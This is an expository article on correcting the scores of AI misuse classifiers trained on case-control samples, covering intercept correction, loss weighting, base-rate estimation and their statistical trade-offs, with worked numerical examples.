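# Correcting a Classifier for Rare AI Misuse Trained on Case-Control Samples with an Estimated Base Rate

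## How classifiers for rare misuse are trained, and why their scores mislead

A misuse classifier estimates how likely it is that someone is using an AI system for a forbidden and harmful purpose, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these classifiers on their chatbot traffic. The most serious kinds of misuse are so rare that a random sample of conversations contains almost none, so developers train on collections in which misuse is often thousands of times more common than in real use. The classifier's probabilities therefore reflect the rate of misuse in the training collection rather than in real traffic. Statisticians studying diseases and wars faced the same problem decades ago, and the two standard corrections are to shift one constant in the fitted model or to weight the training examples. Both require the true rate of misuse, which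 AI developers can usually only estimate.

### From an input to a consequence

A classifier assigns a score between 0 and 1 to a single prompt, a conversation or a whole session of an AI agent. If the score passes a threshold that the developer set beforehand, the system refuses the request or sends the case to a more thorough classifier or a human reviewer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from Google DeepMind that needs little computation. It is a probe, a small model whose input is the internal numbers that the language model already computes while processing a prompt. The probe adds up the evidence in those numbers, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Before this conversion, the total is on the scale of log-odds, ln[p/(1−p)] for a probability p. A probability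 of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has 2.2, 0.2 has −1.4 and 0.0001 has −9.2.

Anthropic chains two classifiers together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a second classifier that uses more compute. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. This fraction of all traffic is called its flag rate.

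### Why the training data are not a sample of traffic

The base rate, τ, is the true fraction of misuse among the examples a classifier will score. An example labelled as misuse is called a positive, and any other example is a negative. If τ is 0.0001, or one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains one positive on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer who wanted 2,000 positives from random traffic would have to label about 20 million conversations.

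So developers get their positive examples elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues combined attack prompts curated by security experts with random chat and coding traffic. They also added "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Cunningham and colleagues trained on synthetic data generated from a constitution, a written specification of what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar pipeline in which the constitution is completed before any training data is created, and its clauses are used both to generate the data and to balance it. Developers choose the share of misuse in these datasets, so it can't be used to estimate how often misuse happens.

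Drawing positives and negatives separately, at rates the designer chooses, is called case-control sampling in epidemiology. The researcher takes all the patients with a disease, or a random selection of them, and a random selection of people without it. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2001) argued for using the same method to study war. Their data had one observation for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. The two countries were at war in 1,042 of the 303,814 observations, or 0.34%, which makes war about 34 times more common than misuse at one in 10,000. Most of the peaceful pairs were like Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other and no realistic prospect of fighting. King and Zeng concluded that researchers could leave nearly 300,000 of these observations uncollected, with only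 a minor effect on their conclusions, and save about 99% of the variable cost of gathering data.

In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, an observation whose probability of being an event is π adds to the precision of the estimates in proportion to π(1−π). The contribution is about 0.0001 when π is 0.0001 and 0.16 when π is 0.2, or 1,600 times as much. A model with any skill gives higher probabilities to real events than to the rest, so an event typically adds more information than a non-event.

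*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves a result for the limiting case in which events become ever rarer while their number still grows. The error of the estimates then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of positives, regardless of the number of negatives. Discarding most of the negatives does not increase the error in that limit, provided that those left still far outnumber the positives.

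Using only four negatives per positive loses some statistical precision. Comparing the average of one feature in the two classes gives a rough idea of how much. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. Suppose traffic contains 2,000 positives and 19,998,000 negatives. Compared with using all the negatives, keeping 8,000 raises the variance by a quarter and the standard error by 12%, while keeping 2,000 raises the standard error by 41%.

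This arithmetic makes the design look better than it is, because it assumes weak features. Wang's variance formula for the reduced sample weights each positive in proportion to one minus its score in that sample. A classifier that separates the classes sharply gives most positives a score near 1, so it loses much more than 12%, and more negatives would help it. The most helpful negatives are those that resemble misuse, but a random 8,000 conversations contain few of them. That is a good reason to add hard negatives by hand, but doing so violates the case-control design's requirement of random selection within each class.

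King and Zeng's advice on how many examples to collect depends on cost. They recommend collecting every positive when positives are scarce. Each further negative is worth less once negatives outnumber positives, so a researcher who pays for every observation will seldom want more than roughly two to five times as many negatives as positives. King and Zeng suggest starting with equal numbers and adding negatives at random until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. If negatives cost nothing, they recommend collecting as many as possible. An AI company can collect raw traffic for almost nothing, but labelling it and training on it cost money.

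AI researchers train classifiers on very different mixes of harmful and harmless examples. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, trained the classifier that routes incoming queries on 6,000 harmless and 4,950 harmful examples, so about 45% were harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had 41,944 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.66% were harmful. They found that plain fine-tuning worked poorly at that imbalance, and they compared remedies including two kinds of resampling that raised the harmful share to 20%.

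### One classifier, two populations

Suppose a developer has 2,000 positives and 8,000 negatives. This four-to-one ratio of negatives to positives is within King and Zeng's range. The positives come from reports of real incidents and from red teams, people the developer engages to attack its system. The negatives are drawn at random from traffic. The fraction of positives in the training sample, written ȳ, is 0.2, and the developer assumes a base rate τ of 0.0001.

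At a given threshold, a classifier's recall is the share of misuse it flags, its false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are misuse. We assume the developer's classifier has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01. These values are realistic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected caught 91.4% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, though it also flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives.

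| | Training sample | One million live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmless | 8,000 | 999,900 |
| Misuse flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Harmless flagged | 80 | 9,999 |
| Flag rate | 18.8% | 1.0% |
| Precision | 95.7% | 0.9% |

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns, because each of them looks at one class only. Precision mixes the classes, and falls from 96% to under 1%. With R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

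precision = τR / [τR + (1 − τ)F].

*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, gives the same formula and states that if R and F stay fixed, precision always falls as the base rate falls.

Test sets for AI detectors tend to contain too many attacks to show how far precision falls when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. They then tested their own detectors at lower rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, which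 is 200 times the rate in the developer's example, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every true one.

The same experiment shows a weakness in the formula, which is that the false positive rate depends on the mix of harmless traffic. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the proportion of hard negatives among the harmless sessions, precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117. The right-hand column of the table is therefore accurate only to the extent that live harmless conversations resemble the 8,000 in the sample.

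A developer can increase precision by raising the threshold, but this lowers recall. Developers set thresholds with false alarms in mind. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. But even when the flag rate is very low, most flags can be false alarms. If misuse made up one in 10,000 of the queries in Anthropic's trial, a system that flagged 0.05% of them could not have had a precision above 20%, because there would have been five flags for every case of misuse.

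### What the number itself means

Both ways of setting a threshold can work even if the score is not a probability, as long as misuse tends to score higher than harmless traffic. The score's actual value matters when someone reads it as the chance of misuse. A reviewer might do this when deciding whether to suspend an account, or an analyst might add up the scores of a month's conversations to estimate how much misuse there was.

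For these uses the scores have to be calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies. Of 200 conversations that score 0.3, about 60 should be misuse. Ordinary training pushes a classifier towards calibration, but only on the training sample. In logistic regression, the best fit makes the average score over the sample exactly equal to the fraction of misuse in the sample, here 0.2. A model that had learned nothing about its inputs would score every conversation 0.2, which is 2,000 times the base rate.

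A model's scores can greatly overstate misuse in live traffic even when it separates the classes well. Suppose the developer's model gives its positives an average score of 0.92. The negatives must then average 0.02, because 0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.2. Live traffic is almost all negatives, so if these resemble the ones in the sample, its average score will also be about 0.02. An analyst who adds up the scores of a million conversations will estimate about 20,000 cases of misuse, when the true number is 100.

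If the classifier is calibrated on its training sample, nine in ten of the training examples that score 0.9 are misuse. But misuse was 2,000 times more common in the sample than it is in live traffic, so the share of misuse among live conversations with that score is much lower.

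## Shifting the intercept to undo the sampling ratio

A million live conversations contain 100 cases of misuse, so each of the 2,000 sampled positives represents 0.05 live cases, and each of the 8,000 sampled negatives represents about 125 harmless conversations. Of every ten training examples that score 0.9, nine are positives, which together represent 0.45 cases of misuse, and one is a negative, which represents about 125 harmless conversations. Misuse therefore makes up about 0.36% of the live conversations that score 0.9.

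The same conversion works for every score. On the log-odds scale it amounts to subtracting one number.

### Why sampling changes only a constant

Write x for the content of a conversation. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a live conversation is misuse are

P(misuse | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | misuse) / P(x | harmless)] × [τ / (1 − τ)].

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier x is among misuse than among other traffic. The second is the odds of misuse before anyone has looked at x. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

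live log-odds = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln[τ / (1 − τ)].

In the training sample the developer chose the share of misuse, ȳ. If the examples within each class are still a random selection, the likelihood ratio is the same as in live traffic, and only the second term differs:

sample log-odds = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln[ȳ / (1 − ȳ)].

Subtracting one line from the other removes the likelihood ratio:

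live log-odds = sample log-odds − ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ].

The last term does not contain x, so it is the same for every conversation. Logistic regression computes log-odds as an intercept plus a weighted sum of features, so the developer subtracts this constant from the intercept and leaves the weights unchanged. This is the intercept correction, which King and Zeng call prior correction.

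Researchers can find the constant without knowing τ if they start from a complete dataset, keep every positive and discard most of the negatives at random. Wang shows that they then need only add the logarithm of the fraction of negatives they kept to the intercept. If they keep 8,000 of the 19,998,000 negatives in 20 million conversations, that fraction is one in 2,499.75, and its logarithm is −7.82. The developer in the running example has no such fraction, because the positives came from red teams and incident reports rather than from the same traffic as the negatives. The developer therefore needs τ to relate the two samples.

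### The correction in numbers

With ȳ = 0.2 and τ = 0.0001, the constant is ln(9,999 × 0.25) = ln(2,499.75) = 7.82. The correction therefore divides the odds of misuse by about 2,500.

| Raw score | Raw log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected score | Misuse per 10,000 live conversations with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −9.21 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −7.82 | 0.0004 | 4 |
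| 0.9 | 2.20 | −5.63 | 0.0036 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −3.23 | 0.038 | 381 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.92 | 0.29 | 2,855 |
| 0.9996 | 7.82 | 0 | 0.50 | 5,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 8,000 |

A model that had learned nothing would give every conversation a raw score of 0.2, which the correction turns into the base rate, as it should. A conversation needs a raw score of about 0.9996 to have a 50% chance of being misuse.

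Almost all the useful range of corrected scores comes from raw scores above 0.99. Rounding raw scores to two decimal places would therefore record everything from a 7% chance of misuse to near certainty as 1.00. Developers who intend to correct their scores later should store the log-odds.

The same factor explains the drop in precision in the earlier table. The training sample had 1,800 true flags and 80 false ones, or odds of 22.5. Dividing by 2,499.75 gives odds of 0.009, which corresponds to the live precision of 0.9%.

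Where software exposes only the score p and not the log-odds, an equivalent formula gives the corrected score p′ directly:

p′ = p(τ/ȳ) / [ p(τ/ȳ) + (1 − p)(1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) ].

### Where the result comes from, and which models it covers

Econometricians and epidemiologists credit different sources for the correction. According to King and Zeng, econometricians trace it to Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977), which credits an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. In epidemiology, *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) credits Anderson with proving the result for discrete inputs in 1972. *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) extended it to inputs of any kind.

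These proofs were needed because Bayes' theorem does not show how to fit the model. Ordinary logistic regression treats the inputs as given and the labels as random, but in a case-control study the designer fixes the number of each label and the inputs vary. Prentice and Pyke showed that, in large samples, a researcher can still fit the standard model as if the data were a random sample and get the right weights and standard errors for them. Breslow and colleagues explained in detail why no other method can estimate the weights more precisely in large samples, unless it assumes something about how the inputs are distributed.

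*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a theorem for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into the probability that is correct at another. The theorem concerns true probabilities, so it applies regardless of the kind of model that produced the estimate. If a model's scores are wrong for its own training population, they will still be wrong after the conversion.

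*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes. The method multiplies each class's score by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. A developer whose classifier distinguishes cyberattacks from biological weapons would use this version, with a separate base rate for each.

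Saerens and colleagues also tested the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of examples from two classes and applied it to test sets with different proportions. When the first class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true proportion raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the classes were equally common, the correction changed nothing. These conditions favoured the correction because the training and test examples of each class were drawn from the same distribution.

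The intercept correction applies to multiplicative-intercept models, in which one constant multiplies the odds for every input. Logistic regression is the standard example. King and Zeng extend the result to neural networks that end in a logistic function, where the developer subtracts the same constant in the final layer. In *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, King and Zeng (2002) also classify many neural networks as multiplicative-intercept models. The Gemini probe described earlier has the right form too.

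Probit regression, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one, does not have this form. If a probit model describes live traffic correctly, changing its intercept will not generally make it describe the case-control sample. The formula for p′ still works for any classifier whose scores are correct probabilities in its training sample, but a logistic last step does not guarantee that they are.

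### What the correction leaves unchanged

The correction subtracts the same number from every conversation's log-odds, so it cannot change how the classifier ranks them. The ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, therefore stays the same, and so does the area under it.

A developer who flags the highest-scoring 0.1% of traffic will flag the same conversations with or without the correction. A developer who instead sets the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors, as Kramár and colleagues did, would get a different threshold after the correction but still flag the same conversations.

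The threshold has to change when the scores are corrected. Suppose the developer's software refuses any request that scores above 0.5. If an engineer corrects the scores but keeps that threshold, the software will refuse only requests whose raw score was above 0.9996, and it may stop catching most misuse.

### Which uses need it

The reviewer who reads scores as probabilities needs the correction because, if τ is right, about 279 in 280 conversations with a raw score of 0.9 are harmless.

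The correction also matters when a developer sets a threshold by weighing costs. Elkan shows that if correct decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to flag a case when its probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

This threshold can be far below 0.5. A bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose much more from a fraud than from annoying a customer. Suppose the developer judges that missing a case of misuse is as bad as 99 false alarms. The threshold is then 0.01 for corrected scores, or 0.96 for raw scores. If the developer applied 0.01 to the raw scores by mistake, the system would flag conversations whose chance of being misuse was as low as about one in 250,000. Applying 0.01 to the corrected scores leads to the same decisions as applying 0.96 to the raw scores, and both depend on the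 same estimate of τ.

A third use of the corrected scores is counting expected cases. Suppose a review queue holds 1,000 conversations with raw scores of 0.99. The raw scores add up to 990 expected cases of misuse, while the corrected scores add up to 38. Across all live traffic, the corrected scores should add up to about 100 per million conversations, rather than the 20,000 the analyst got earlier from the raw scores. But that total is poor evidence of how common misuse is, because the assumed rate of one in 10,000 was used to correct every score.

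### A separate bias when positives are few

King and Zeng describe another error in logistic regression. When events are few, the fitted model tends to underestimate the probability of an event, even if the data are a random sample and the base rate is right.

Their explanation uses a single feature that tends to be higher for events. The sample has many non-events, so it shows clearly how high their values go. But it has only a handful of events, and the lowest value among them is usually well above the lowest in the population. The model therefore places the boundary between the classes too far towards the events.

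For a model with one feature whose weight is fixed at 1, King and Zeng give a rough approximation of the bias in the intercept:

bias ≈ (π̄ − 0.5) / [n π̄ (1 − π̄)],

where n is the sample size and π̄ is the average probability of an event in the sample. For the developer's 10,000 examples, with π̄ = 0.2, this is −0.3/1,600, or about −0.0002. That is trivial beside the 7.82 of the intercept correction. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations with ten positives, the bias would be −0.05, which makes the estimated odds about 5% too low. When events are rare, the bias is close to −1/(2n₁) for n₁ positives, so collecting more negatives does almost nothing to reduce it.

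The approximation covers only part of the problem, because standard predictions also ignore uncertainty in the fitted weights. Ignoring it again tends to make the estimated probability of a rare event too low. King and Zeng simulated samples of 20,000 observations, of which about 30 (0.15%) were events, and compared standard predictions with their method, which allows for both problems. At the input where the two differed most, the gap averaged 1.8 percentage points.

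King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks. A misuse probe may have thousands of weights, enough that it might separate all 10,000 training examples perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution. The weights can grow without limit, pushing scores towards 0 and 1, and subtracting 7.82 from a very large log-odds makes no practical difference. Firth's 1993 method adds a penalty that keeps the weights finite even then. King and Zeng found that its estimates were almost always within half a percent of those from their own bias correction.

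### The five premises

The case for using corrected scores on live traffic can be set out as an argument:

1. The positives are a random draw from real misuse.
2. The negatives are a random draw from real traffic that is not misuse.
3. The developer knows τ.
4. The model can represent the true log-odds.
5. The labels are right.

If all five hold, then, apart from estimation error, the corrected score is the probability that a live conversation is misuse.

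The premises about how the positives and negatives were drawn amount to assuming label shift. The two classes can be more or less common in live traffic than in training, but the inputs within each class must keep the same distribution. Both Elkan and Saerens et al. state this assumption and derive their formulas from it. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) expresses it as a rule that an example's chance of entering the sample may depend on its label, but not on anything else about it.

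King and Zeng show how easily a study can break this rule with the example of a researcher who compares all the liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so the model will partly learn to recognise people who go to hospital. One remedy is to take the comparison group from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, though the results then apply only to the kind of people who get tested. Incident reports have the same problem because they contain only misuse that somebody noticed and reported.

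No constant can correct for this kind of selection, because the size of the error depends on the input. Suppose one style of attack is ten times as common among the red team's examples as it is in real misuse. The corrected odds for conversations in that style will be ten times too high, so a corrected score of 0.29 should have been 0.038. Scores will be too low for attacks that the red team neglected.

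Oversampling hard negatives causes an error in the other direction. If they make up 1% of harmless traffic but 20% of the training negatives, the corrected odds for these conversations, which are the hardest to judge, will be 20 times too low.

King and Zeng could easily find τ in their work on war because historians have lists of wars and anyone can count pairs of countries. No such list exists for AI misuse, and τ cannot be estimated from the training data. Breslow and colleagues note that a case-control sample does not determine the intercept, and King and Zeng (2002) point out that collecting more data of this kind does not help. If τ is set to one in 10,000 but the true rate is one in 100,000, all the corrected odds are ten times too high. King and Zeng recommend using a range of values for τ when the exact figure is unknown.

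The assumption that the model can represent the true log-odds is most doubtful for the highest scores. A corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0.9996, or odds of 2,500 to one in the training sample. Even if all 2,000 positives had that score, we would expect fewer than one negative to share it, so the developer cannot check the score's accuracy by counting examples. The model extrapolates it from lower scores, where there were enough examples of both classes to fit a pattern.

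Small errors in scores near 1 become large after the correction. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.999 to a group of conversations, and 99% of that group in the sample are misuse. The raw error is less than one percentage point, but the corrected score is 0.29 when it should be 0.038. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as independent evidence and so tend to produce scores too close to 0 or 1, even though they often rank cases correctly. For these classifiers, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

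Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from training. This can detect miscalibration in the middle of the model's range, but not a wrong τ or a difference between the red team's attacks and real ones, because the held-back examples came from the same sources as the training examples.

Wrong labels are a problem even in the developer's random negatives. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random 8,000 conversations contain 0.8 cases of misuse on average, and unless someone finds and removes them, they are labelled harmless in the training data. One wrong label in 8,000 hardly affects most scores, but near a corrected score of 0.5, where the sample should contain less than one true negative, it could be the only apparent evidence that such conversations are ever harmless.

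## Weighting the training loss to match the population

The intercept correction adjusts the scores after training and relies on the model having the correct functional form. The other standard correction changes the training itself. Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, proposed weighting each class by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

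### The weighted likelihood

Ordinary logistic regression looks for the scores p that maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of ln p over the positives plus the sum of ln(1 − p) over the negatives. Machine learning engineers minimise the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the cross-entropy loss. Manski and Lerman's version is

w₁ × [sum of ln p over the positives] + w₀ × [sum of ln(1 − p) over the negatives],

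with w₁ = τ/ȳ and w₀ = (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ).

In the running example, w₁ is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 and w₀ is 0.9999/0.8 = 1.25. One negative therefore counts as much as 2,500 positives, and the intercept correction divides the odds by the same factor. The 2,000 positives have a total weight of 1 and the 8,000 negatives a total weight of 9,999, so the weighted sample has the same mix as live traffic.

The resulting scores need no later correction. The best weighted fit makes the weighted average score equal to τ, so a model that had learned nothing would give every conversation a score of 0.0001. If all five premises hold, then as the sample grows, the weighted fit and the corrected unweighted fit approach the same scores.

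During training, the program adjusts the model after processing each small group of examples, called a batch. A batch of 64 drawn at random from the developer's sample contains about 13 positives and 51 negatives. The 13 positives have a combined weight of 0.0064, about a two-hundredth of the weight of one negative.

Each example pushes the model's intercept up or down with a force equal to its weight times its error. If every score starts at 0.5, each negative pushes down with a force of 0.62 and each positive pushes up with 0.00025, so training begins by driving all the scores down. The two classes balance once the average score is near 0.0001, because the negatives' errors are then tiny. This balance is easily upset, since one negative with a score of 0.01 pushes about twice as hard as all the positives in its batch.

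### Weighting in the opposite direction

Engineers often do the reverse and give the rare class more weight. A common recipe gives both classes the same total weight, which in the running example means 2.5 for each positive and 0.625 for each negative. A model that had learned nothing would then score every conversation 0.5, which is further from the base rate than 0.2.

A developer can still recover live probabilities from such a model by subtracting ln 9,999 = 9.21 from the log-odds, because the weighted sample is half misuse. Subtracting the usual 7.82 would leave the odds four times too high.

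Copying the positives has the same effect as giving them more weight. Wang shows that adding an average of λ extra copies of each positive raises the intercept by ln(1 + λ). When the number of copies varies at random, copying also raises the variance of the estimates by up to 25%, even if the researcher then uses weights to cancel the copying.

### When the true log-odds curve bends

The two repairs give different answers when the model cannot represent the true log-odds. Suppose the developer's classifier uses one feature, the number of warning signs in a conversation (0, 1 or 2). Among harmless conversations, 90% have no signs, 9% have one and 1% have two. Among misuse conversations, the figures are 5%, 60% and 35%.

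The first warning sign raises the true log-odds by 4.8, but the second raises them by only 1.7. A logistic model with this one feature has to add the same amount for each sign, so it fits a straight line to a curve. The other four premises hold, and the developer has the right τ. The table shows what each method predicts for a million live conversations if the training sample matches these percentages exactly.

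| Warning signs | Training positives | Training negatives | Actual live misuse | Predicted after intercept correction | Predicted by weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7,200 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 720 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | 700 | 80 | 35 | 256 | 50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 309 | 100 |

The intercept correction predicts three times too much misuse, and nearly all of the excess is in conversations with two signs. In the training sample, the model gave these conversations a score of 0.985, and 90% of them were misuse. The error looks modest as a difference in probability, but it makes the odds 7.5 times too high. Because the correction divides all odds by 2,500, they remain too high by the same factor.

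The weighted fit gets the total number of misuse cases right, because logistic regression matches the total in the population it is fitted to. Its estimate for each group is still wrong, and for conversations with no signs or one sign it is worse than the intercept correction. It does better for conversations with two signs, the group where the developer has a decision to make. The true chance of misuse there is 0.35%. The weighted model estimates 0.5%, and the intercept-corrected model estimates 2.5%. At the earlier threshold of 1%, the intercept-corrected model would flag all 10,034 of these conversations, and the weighted model would flag none.

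Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, explain why the fits differ. Logistic regression is fitted to make probabilities, rather than log-odds, right on average. A given error in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 0.5, so the fit is most accurate there. In the developer's training sample, the group nearest 0.5 is the one with a single warning sign. In live traffic every probability is below 1%, and the group with two signs has the most influence because its probability is highest.

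The corrected unweighted fit therefore depends on how many negatives the developer collected. With 2,000 negatives instead of 8,000, it would produce a different line, however large the sample grew. The weighted fit estimates the line that best fits live traffic, whatever the number of negatives.

Fithian and Hastie show that the choice can even reverse the sign of an effect. In their invented example, eating oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for the 10% of people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A logistic model without an interaction between the two features gives oatmeal a single effect, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when the model is fitted to the whole population and by 0.44 when it is fitted to equal numbers of patients and healthy people. Neither estimate is right for everyone, but the population fit gives more weight to the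 people who are likely to fall ill.

The developer could fix the warning-sign model by adding a feature for having both signs, and the two methods would then agree. Larger models are harder to fix. Fithian and Hastie point out that a model with 1,000 features would need 500,500 more to include every quadratic term, and would still lack the cubic terms.

### How much precision weighting costs

Xie and Manski (1989), in *The logit model and response based samples*, argued that researchers should use the unweighted fit only if they really believe the logistic form. If the form is wrong, they wrote, the unweighted fit has no natural interpretation, while the weighted fit still estimates the best logistic predictor for the population.

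King and Zeng similarly recommend the intercept correction to researchers who are confident in their model's form and features, and weighting to everyone else who knows τ. They also warn that the usual formula for standard errors is badly wrong after weighting. An alternative, White's estimator, came close to the true values in their simulations.

The case against weighting is that it wastes data. When the model is right, Wang proves that the corrected unweighted fit is at least as precise as the weighted one in large samples of rare events. For a model in which only the intercept is unknown, Wang's formulas give a simple ratio:

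variance of weighted fit / variance of unweighted fit = [average of 1/(1 − s)] × [average of (1 − s)],

where s is a positive's raw score and both averages run over the positives. If every positive has the same score, the ratio is 1 and weighting costs nothing. Suppose instead that half of the developer's positives score 0.85 and half score 0.99, for an average of 0.92. The ratio is then 53.3 × 0.08, or about 4.3, so the weighted fit would need more than four times as much data to be equally precise. The loss comes from the few negatives with very high scores. At 0.99 the sample has about ten of them beside 1,000 positives, and after weighting those ten outweigh the 1,000 by 25 to one.

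King and Zeng say that weighting does not lose much precision, but Scott (2006) reports much bigger losses in *The Analysis of Population-based Case Control Studies*. In a study of meningitis in Auckland, the weighted estimates were about 50% efficient, meaning that an unweighted fit would have been as precise with about half the data. In a brain cancer study, they were less than 20% efficient.

The size of the weights probably explains much of this disagreement. King and Zeng's simulations of the two methods discarded at most 90% of the non-events, so one non-event never counted for more than ten events. Scott mentions a rule of thumb that the largest weight should be at most ten times the smallest. The Auckland researchers sampled patients at about 400 times the rate of healthy children, and the ratio in the developer's example is 2,500. Scott's figures are therefore the better guide to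 how large the disadvantage of weighting would be here, although that also depends on the features and how strongly they predict misuse.

Scott also questions whether weighting is as robust as its supporters believe. Scott and Wild (2002), in *On the robustness of weighted methods for fitting models to case–control data*, had concluded that this belief is "not always justified". They studied mild errors in the model's form, reasoning that routine checks should catch large ones.

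Scott's review describes one of their examples, which has a single feature x and true log-odds of −9.21 + 4x − 0.6x², so the curve flattens as x rises. One person in 400 has the disease. A straight line fitted without weights to equal numbers of cases and controls has a slope of 2.61, which matches the curve's slope at x = 1.16. The weighted line has a slope of 1.89, which matches the curve's slope at x = 1.76, where the disease is more common. Which line is better depends on the values of x that matter to the user.

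With 200 cases and 200 controls, however, the weighted fit in this example was only 16% efficient and had a noticeable small-sample bias. Its average squared error was larger than the unweighted fit's, even when Scott measured error against the population's best line.

Scott suggests limiting the weights as a compromise. Counting each control as ten cases instead of 400 raised the efficiency to 70% and moved the matching point about halfway from 1.16 to the weighted fit's 1.76. The developer could do the same, but the model would still need an intercept correction. If each negative counts as ten positives, a factor of 250 remains, so the developer would subtract ln 250 = 5.52 from the intercept.

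Whether to weight depends on whether the error from the model's shape is larger than the error from chance. More data reduces only the error from chance. In the warning-sign example, the shape error is a factor of 7.5, while chance variation in the 80 negatives with two signs is only about 11%, so weighting is clearly better for that group. In Scott and Wild's example, the curve bends so slightly that a standard test on 400 people would miss the bend half the time, and chance matters more.

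A developer can get some evidence on this by fitting the model with and without weights, which Scott recommends doing routinely. If the estimates are similar, the developer can choose the more precise fit. A large difference is a sign that the model has the wrong shape. In the warning-sign example, each sign adds 3.96 to the log-odds in the unweighted model and 2.71 in the weighted model.

### What happens when the estimate of τ changes

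Suppose the developer learns that misuse is closer to one in 100,000 than one in 10,000. With the intercept correction, the developer subtracts another 2.30 from the log-odds and has new scores immediately. The weighted loss depends on τ, so the developer has to change the weights and retrain. Trying ten plausible values of τ this way takes ten training runs instead of ten subtractions.

Shifting the weighted model's intercept instead would bring back the problem that weighting was meant to avoid, because the best line for one base rate may not be the best for another. The error is small if every live conversation has a low probability of misuse. In the warning-sign example, lowering τ tenfold cuts the weighted model's predictions to almost exactly a tenth in each group. A classifier that gives some live conversations a high probability of misuse could change more, and the developer would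 have to refit it to find out whether it does.

### Hard negatives chosen by score

Both repairs assume that the negatives are a random selection, and hard negatives violate that assumption. To find hard negatives, a developer might train a pilot model, use it to score a large pool of traffic, and keep more of the high-scoring negatives. The chance of keeping a negative then depends on its content, so no single constant can correct for the sampling.

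The derivation of the intercept correction still works if the constant becomes a function of x. Suppose the developer keeps every positive in the pool and keeps a negative with content x with probability π(x). Then

sample log-odds = live log-odds − ln π(x).

*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) builds the sampling correction into training. For every example, positive or negative, the program adds −ln π(x) to the model's log-odds before computing the loss, where π(x) is the probability of sampling a negative with content x. In live use, the program leaves this term out, and the model's output is already the live log-odds.

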